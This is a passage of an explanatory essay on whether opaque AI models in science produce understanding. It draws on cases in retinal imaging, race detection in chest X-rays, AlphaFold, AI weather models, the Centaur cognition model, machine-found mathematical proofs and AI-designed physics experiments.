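Delavari and colleagues then taught the five differences to 26 ophthalmologists, whose accuracy rose from 51.6 per cent, close to chance, to 65.9 per cent. A group of 31 people with no medical expertise improved just as much. The training included feedback after each answer, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing examples rather than from learning the differences.

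These people learned to see something real that nobody had known how to see before. But they remained far less accurate than the 2018 network, so it must use much more than five weak differences. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a study of residents of the Japanese island of Kumejima, still describes the features behind such predictions as elusive.

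The same group later trained networks on photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) found that the saliency maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. They suggest that women with the disease may be more prone to swelling at the centre and men to the growth of abnormal vessels. This time they have not measured the differences in new photographs, so the maps are the only evidence for this suggestion.

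### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists generally assume that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on chest X-rays labelled with patients' self-reported race. The networks identified race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The researchers treat race as a social rather than biological category, which made it harder to see what in an X-ray could indicate it.

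They tested one suspected cue after another.

| Test | AUC for identifying race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build combined | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays without bone-density information (Black patients) | 0.95–0.96 |
| X-rays with the areas highlighted by saliency maps covered | 0.67 or more |

The networks still did well when the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, leaving no anatomy that a person could make out. In most cases, one-ninth of the picture was enough for almost full accuracy. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the information was spread throughout the image. They could not name any feature that carried it but accepted that a combination of cues might be partly responsible.

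Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted how many pixels in each X-ray had each shade of grey and gave a model only those counts. It distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.99 for networks that saw whole images. Some of this performance may come from pooling hospitals that differ in both their equipment and their patients. However, the best result within a single hospital group, for distinguishing Black patients from white ones, was still 0.74.

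Part of the answer seems to be how hospitals take the pictures. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that later research found that recording settings, such as the patient's position relative to the beam, were major contributors. Gichoya and colleagues had assumed that these practices did not depend on race in two of their data sets.

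*RadDiff* (2026) describes an AI system that compares two sets of X-rays and lists their differences in words. Its developers applied it to X-rays that a network had confidently classified as coming from white or Asian patients. Most of the differences concerned either medical procedures, such as where the tips of implanted catheters lay, or how often the lungs looked normal. The developers conclude that non-biological cues largely drive the predictions. This conclusion is too strong, because the system describes how the two sets differ, not which differences the network used. A catheter also can't be the main cue if most ninths of an X-ray are each enough for the network to make the prediction.

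For patients, it matters more whether a network trained to find disease uses race as a shortcut. Sutariya and Petersen trained such a network, froze its weights, and tested how well a small classifier could predict a patient's race from the features it had learned. The AUC was 0.64, far below that of networks trained to identify race. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 on images from another hospital and barely affected the diagnoses, but it didn't change the AUC on images from the original hospital.

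MIT News (2024) reports that the models best at predicting demographic traits also have the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This is a correlation, and Sutariya and Petersen cite evidence that such gaps tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and disease.

Nobody has yet fully explained the original result, and people have learned nothing about the body from it. But hospitals can no longer assume that a network can't detect race in their archived X-rays just because their radiologists can't.

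### Protein shapes without folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take years, but DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it from the protein's amino acid sequence. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that in a blind contest, AlphaFold's typical error along the chain's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was almost three times as large.

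The network receives a protein's sequence along with the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network was not trained to simulate folding, and with enough of these clues it could predict the final shape without containing anything about how the chain folds into it.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, found evidence that AlphaFold has learned some physics. They withheld the evolutionarily related sequences it normally uses and gave it candidate shapes for a protein, some nearly right and some wrong. Its confidence scores ranked the candidates by accuracy very well. Roney and Ovchinnikov argue that the network has learned an approximate energy function, a measure of how stable each shape would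 be, and needs the related sequences mainly to narrow the search.

Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) reached a more negative conclusion in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*. They compared the series of shapes that several prediction programs generate with laboratory data on how proteins fold. The programs captured a little about the folding route, but less than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length. Their intermediate shapes did not match those found in experiments.

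These results are compatible, since a program can predict a protein's stable shape without predicting the path by which the protein folds into it. But what programs have learned about stable shapes also has gaps. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, tested newer programs, including AlphaFold 3, which also predict where small molecules attach to proteins. They altered the amino acids at an attachment site so that the molecule should no longer stick there. The programs often put it in the same place anyway, as if reproducing a memorised structure of the original protein.

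Biologists have learned a lot from the shapes without settling this question. In *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates* (2024), Deneke, Blaha and colleagues used a version of AlphaFold to search for proteins that fit together on the surface of sperm. It predicted that a little-studied protein, Tmem81, joins two others known to be essential for fertilisation. The researchers then showed that male zebrafish and mice need Tmem81 to be fertile, and that in zebrafish the three proteins together form the site where a protein on the egg attaches.

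That explains how sperm and egg bind without mentioning AlphaFold, and experiments support it, as they did Kekulé's ring. But AlphaFold's predictions don't explain how a protein folds, because they leave out the folding process.

### Disturbing a model atmosphere

AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather, are now in daily use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one alongside its conventional model since February 2025.

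Meteorologists have an advantage over eye doctors in testing models, because they already know how the atmosphere should respond to many disturbances. Hakim and Masanam (2024), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, used this knowledge to test Pangu-Weather, a network from the Chinese company Huawei. They started it from average conditions, which never occur on a real day, and added one disturbance at a time. Steady heating in the tropics set off the large-scale waves that theory predicts. A local disturbance in the middle latitudes grew into a storm with realistic fronts, and another over the tropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane.

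A network that had only memorised past weather maps would have had trouble with these unnatural starting points, so the experiments are good evidence that the actual network has learned relationships that hold beyond its training data.

Other tests exposed failures. In the real atmosphere, tiny differences grow rapidly, which is why forecasts more than about two weeks ahead are so poor. Selz and Craig (2023) found in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that very small disturbances grew far too slowly in Pangu-Weather. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all the strongest storms from another network's training data, and the network then forecast such storms as much too weak. When they removed these storms from only one ocean, the network partly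 made up for the gap with what it had learned from the other oceans.

In all of these experiments, researchers used known physics to test the network. Learning something new about the weather from such a model is harder. Vonich and Hakim (2024) tried to do this in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave From Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*. They used GraphCast, a DeepMind network, to work out which small changes to the starting conditions would have most improved the forecast of a severe heatwave. The changes removed more than 90 per cent of the error in the ten-day forecast and also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. In longer forecasts, they found some improvement up to about 23 days ahead, and they suggest the atmosphere may be predictable for about that long.

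The suggestion depends on how fast small errors grow, and Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather gets this wrong. If GraphCast has the same fault, the 23-day figure may reflect the networks rather than the atmosphere. The two models' agreement is weak reassurance, because they learned from similar data in similar ways.

### Centaur and the psychology of choice

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of experiment, such as one for gambling and another for memory. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a single model for many kinds. They further trained Llama, an open language model, on transcripts of 160 experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, was better than the psychologists' own models at predicting the choices of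 people who were not in its training data. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story.

Centaur predicts better than the short theories it replaces, but it has 70 billion parameters and nobody can read it. Binz and colleagues showed one way to get a short theory back. In one experiment, people chose the better of two products using ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. A language model proposed that people count the favourable ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule predicted people's choices less well than Centaur did, so the researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur predicted correctly.

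The choices that Centaur predicted but the tie-breaking rule missed showed that people sometimes follow the best expert even when more experts favour the other product. If the best expert favours one product and two weaker experts favour the other, the tie-breaking rule always picks the second. The researchers replaced it with a rule that weighs both the number of experts and their quality, and the new rule predicted about as well as Centaur. They used Centaur to find which of the simple rule's errors were worth studying, because some errors are only noise, but a choice that Centaur can predict must have some pattern behind it.

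The title of the Centaur paper describes the model as capturing human cognition. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) reply in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that predicting well doesn't show that the model works like a mind. They found that it could repeat back 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. A theory of short-term memory has to account for that limit, but a model fitted to choices can do well in ordinary experiments without having the limit.

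Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give one particular answer. A person would follow the order, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people make under the original instructions. This suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the transcripts rather than on the instructions.

The critics are right that Centaur doesn't explain the mind, but their objections don't affect the rule about expert ratings, which psychologists can state in a sentence and test on new participants.

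### A proof too long to read

In mathematics, part of the difficulty is understanding the output itself. A retinal network's answer, "male", is clear, and only how the network reached it is hidden. But an AI system's proof may be too long or strange for people to follow, even if they understand the system completely.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error of this estimate for the primes up to x is always less than

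√x × ln x / 8π

once x is above a few thousand. For one million the limit is about 550, and the actual error is 130. Before 2026, mathematicians had confirmed the hypothesis in an enormous number of cases but could not prove it for all of them.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Steed (2026), in an article for the Chinese science site Guokr, describes it as about 17 million lines of code that had passed a line-by-line machine check. A version of 76,000 lines followed within days, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

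Someone who spent 30 seconds on each line, 40 hours a week, would need about 68 years to read the first version and about four months to read the second. Lean proofs spell out steps that a textbook would skip, so the ideas may take up much less space than either version does. But someone could check every line and still not see why the proof works.

Mathematicians have faced this distinction before. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. The geometer William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over their proof arose because people also wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

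Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is very useful, because mathematicians had proved many theorems that assumed it, and those theorems now hold unconditionally. It is less clear what they have learned about why it is true. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If the person directing the work fell behind, others will need time to understand the proof. But they can examine every step of it, which nobody studying the face classifier or Deep Patient could do with those models.

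Experts can also recognise the ideas in a proof even when it is very long. OpenAI's models produced a 1,147-page proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a theory of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of outside experts accepted it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026) complained that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. They could do so only because they recognised where its ideas came from. Steed reports that physicists saw the result as confirming what they had already assumed, so they mainly gained certainty rather than a new view of the force.

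In an older case, an opaque network led mathematicians to a proof that people understand. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a network to predict a property of a knot called its signature from measurements of the geometry around the knot. Nobody had expected the two to be closely connected. Attribution scores showed that three of the measurements mattered most, and mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope. They found counterexamples to their first conjecture relating the slope to the signature, then corrected it and proved the new version without using the network in the proof.

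### Physics that no physicist understands

Mario Krenn's "dystopia of future science" comes from his experience with outputs that are hard to understand. His programs design physics experiments, and other software can confirm that a design works. He and the philosopher Heather Champion contrast two cases in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026). In 2017 his group understood a computer-designed method for entangling particles of light, which means linking them so that measurements on one are correlated with measurements on another. Understanding such a design usually takes weeks, but it gives physicists an idea they can use elsewhere.

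More recently, Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. The program found more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than those human experts had developed over decades. After half a year of analysis, the researchers still did not understand the overall idea. They could calculate what each design would do, but could not explain why it was better. The plans show every component, so the designs aren't opaque in the way a network's weights are. Krenn and Champion expect more cases like this.

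The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. By this test, an oracle that correctly predicted every experiment in particle physics would give no understanding. Newsroom America reports that Krenn finds solutions beyond physicists' grasp unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

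De Regt's test also helped Krenn's group in practice. They wrote a program, Theseus, that represents an experiment as a graph of points and lines and removes every unnecessary line. When Theseus solved one problem about entanglement, the researchers saw at once why the solution worked and extended it to more complicated cases. So whether people understand a program's answer can depend on the form it takes.

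In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) argue that science needs models whose concepts experts can grasp. Krenn and Champion doubt that looking inside a model is the best way to grasp its concepts. People learn from one another by asking questions and doing exercises rather than by examining each other's neurons, so Krenn and Champion propose building AI teachers that work this way. They know of no serious attempt to build one in science. Such a teacher would need checking, since language models often give reasons that did not produce their answers.

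The detector designs can at least be checked, and so could the answers to most of the problems that physicists set for AI in 2026. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague assembled from unpublished research results, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day to work out. Steed reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, after the physicists confirmed its claim that some of the human solutions were wrong.

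Quantum gravity, the search for a theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, has no such check. Steed reports that one researcher has used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new approach to it, which neither an experiment nor a machine can currently verify. People can know that the Riemann hypothesis is true before they understand the proof, but if nobody could understand or test a theory of quantum gravity, they would not know whether it was true.

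### From a prediction to an idea

In each case that led to understanding, someone drew a claim from the model that people could state and test without it. People can count blood vessel branches, breed fish that lack Tmem81, or check a rule about expert ratings against new choices. Even a doubtful saliency map was good enough for the retina research, because measurements ruled out nine of the 14 hypotheses it helped inspire.

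Nobody has found a claim like this for the chest X-rays that explains most of the networks' success. The information is spread across almost the whole picture, so researchers can't point to a particular feature and measure it. They lack such a claim for the detector designs for a different reason. They can measure everything about the designs but still have no idea to guide what they try next. Examining a model's internals would therefore help in some of these cases but not others.

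How easily scientists can test a guess also matters. Delavari and colleagues could test 14 guesses on photographs they already had, and the mathematicians could use a computer to look for counterexamples to their conjecture. A biologist with 14 guesses about fertilisation would need to breed 14 kinds of fish, so they would gain more from a faithful explanation of the model.

The claims differ in how much they explain. Tmem81 is part of a mechanism, so it helps explain why sperm bind to eggs. The extra vessel branches in men's eyes are only a pattern, like Balmer's formula before Bohr explained it. The new photographs showed that the pattern exists outside the network, which reduced what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, but biologists would still have to find out what makes the vessels grow that way.
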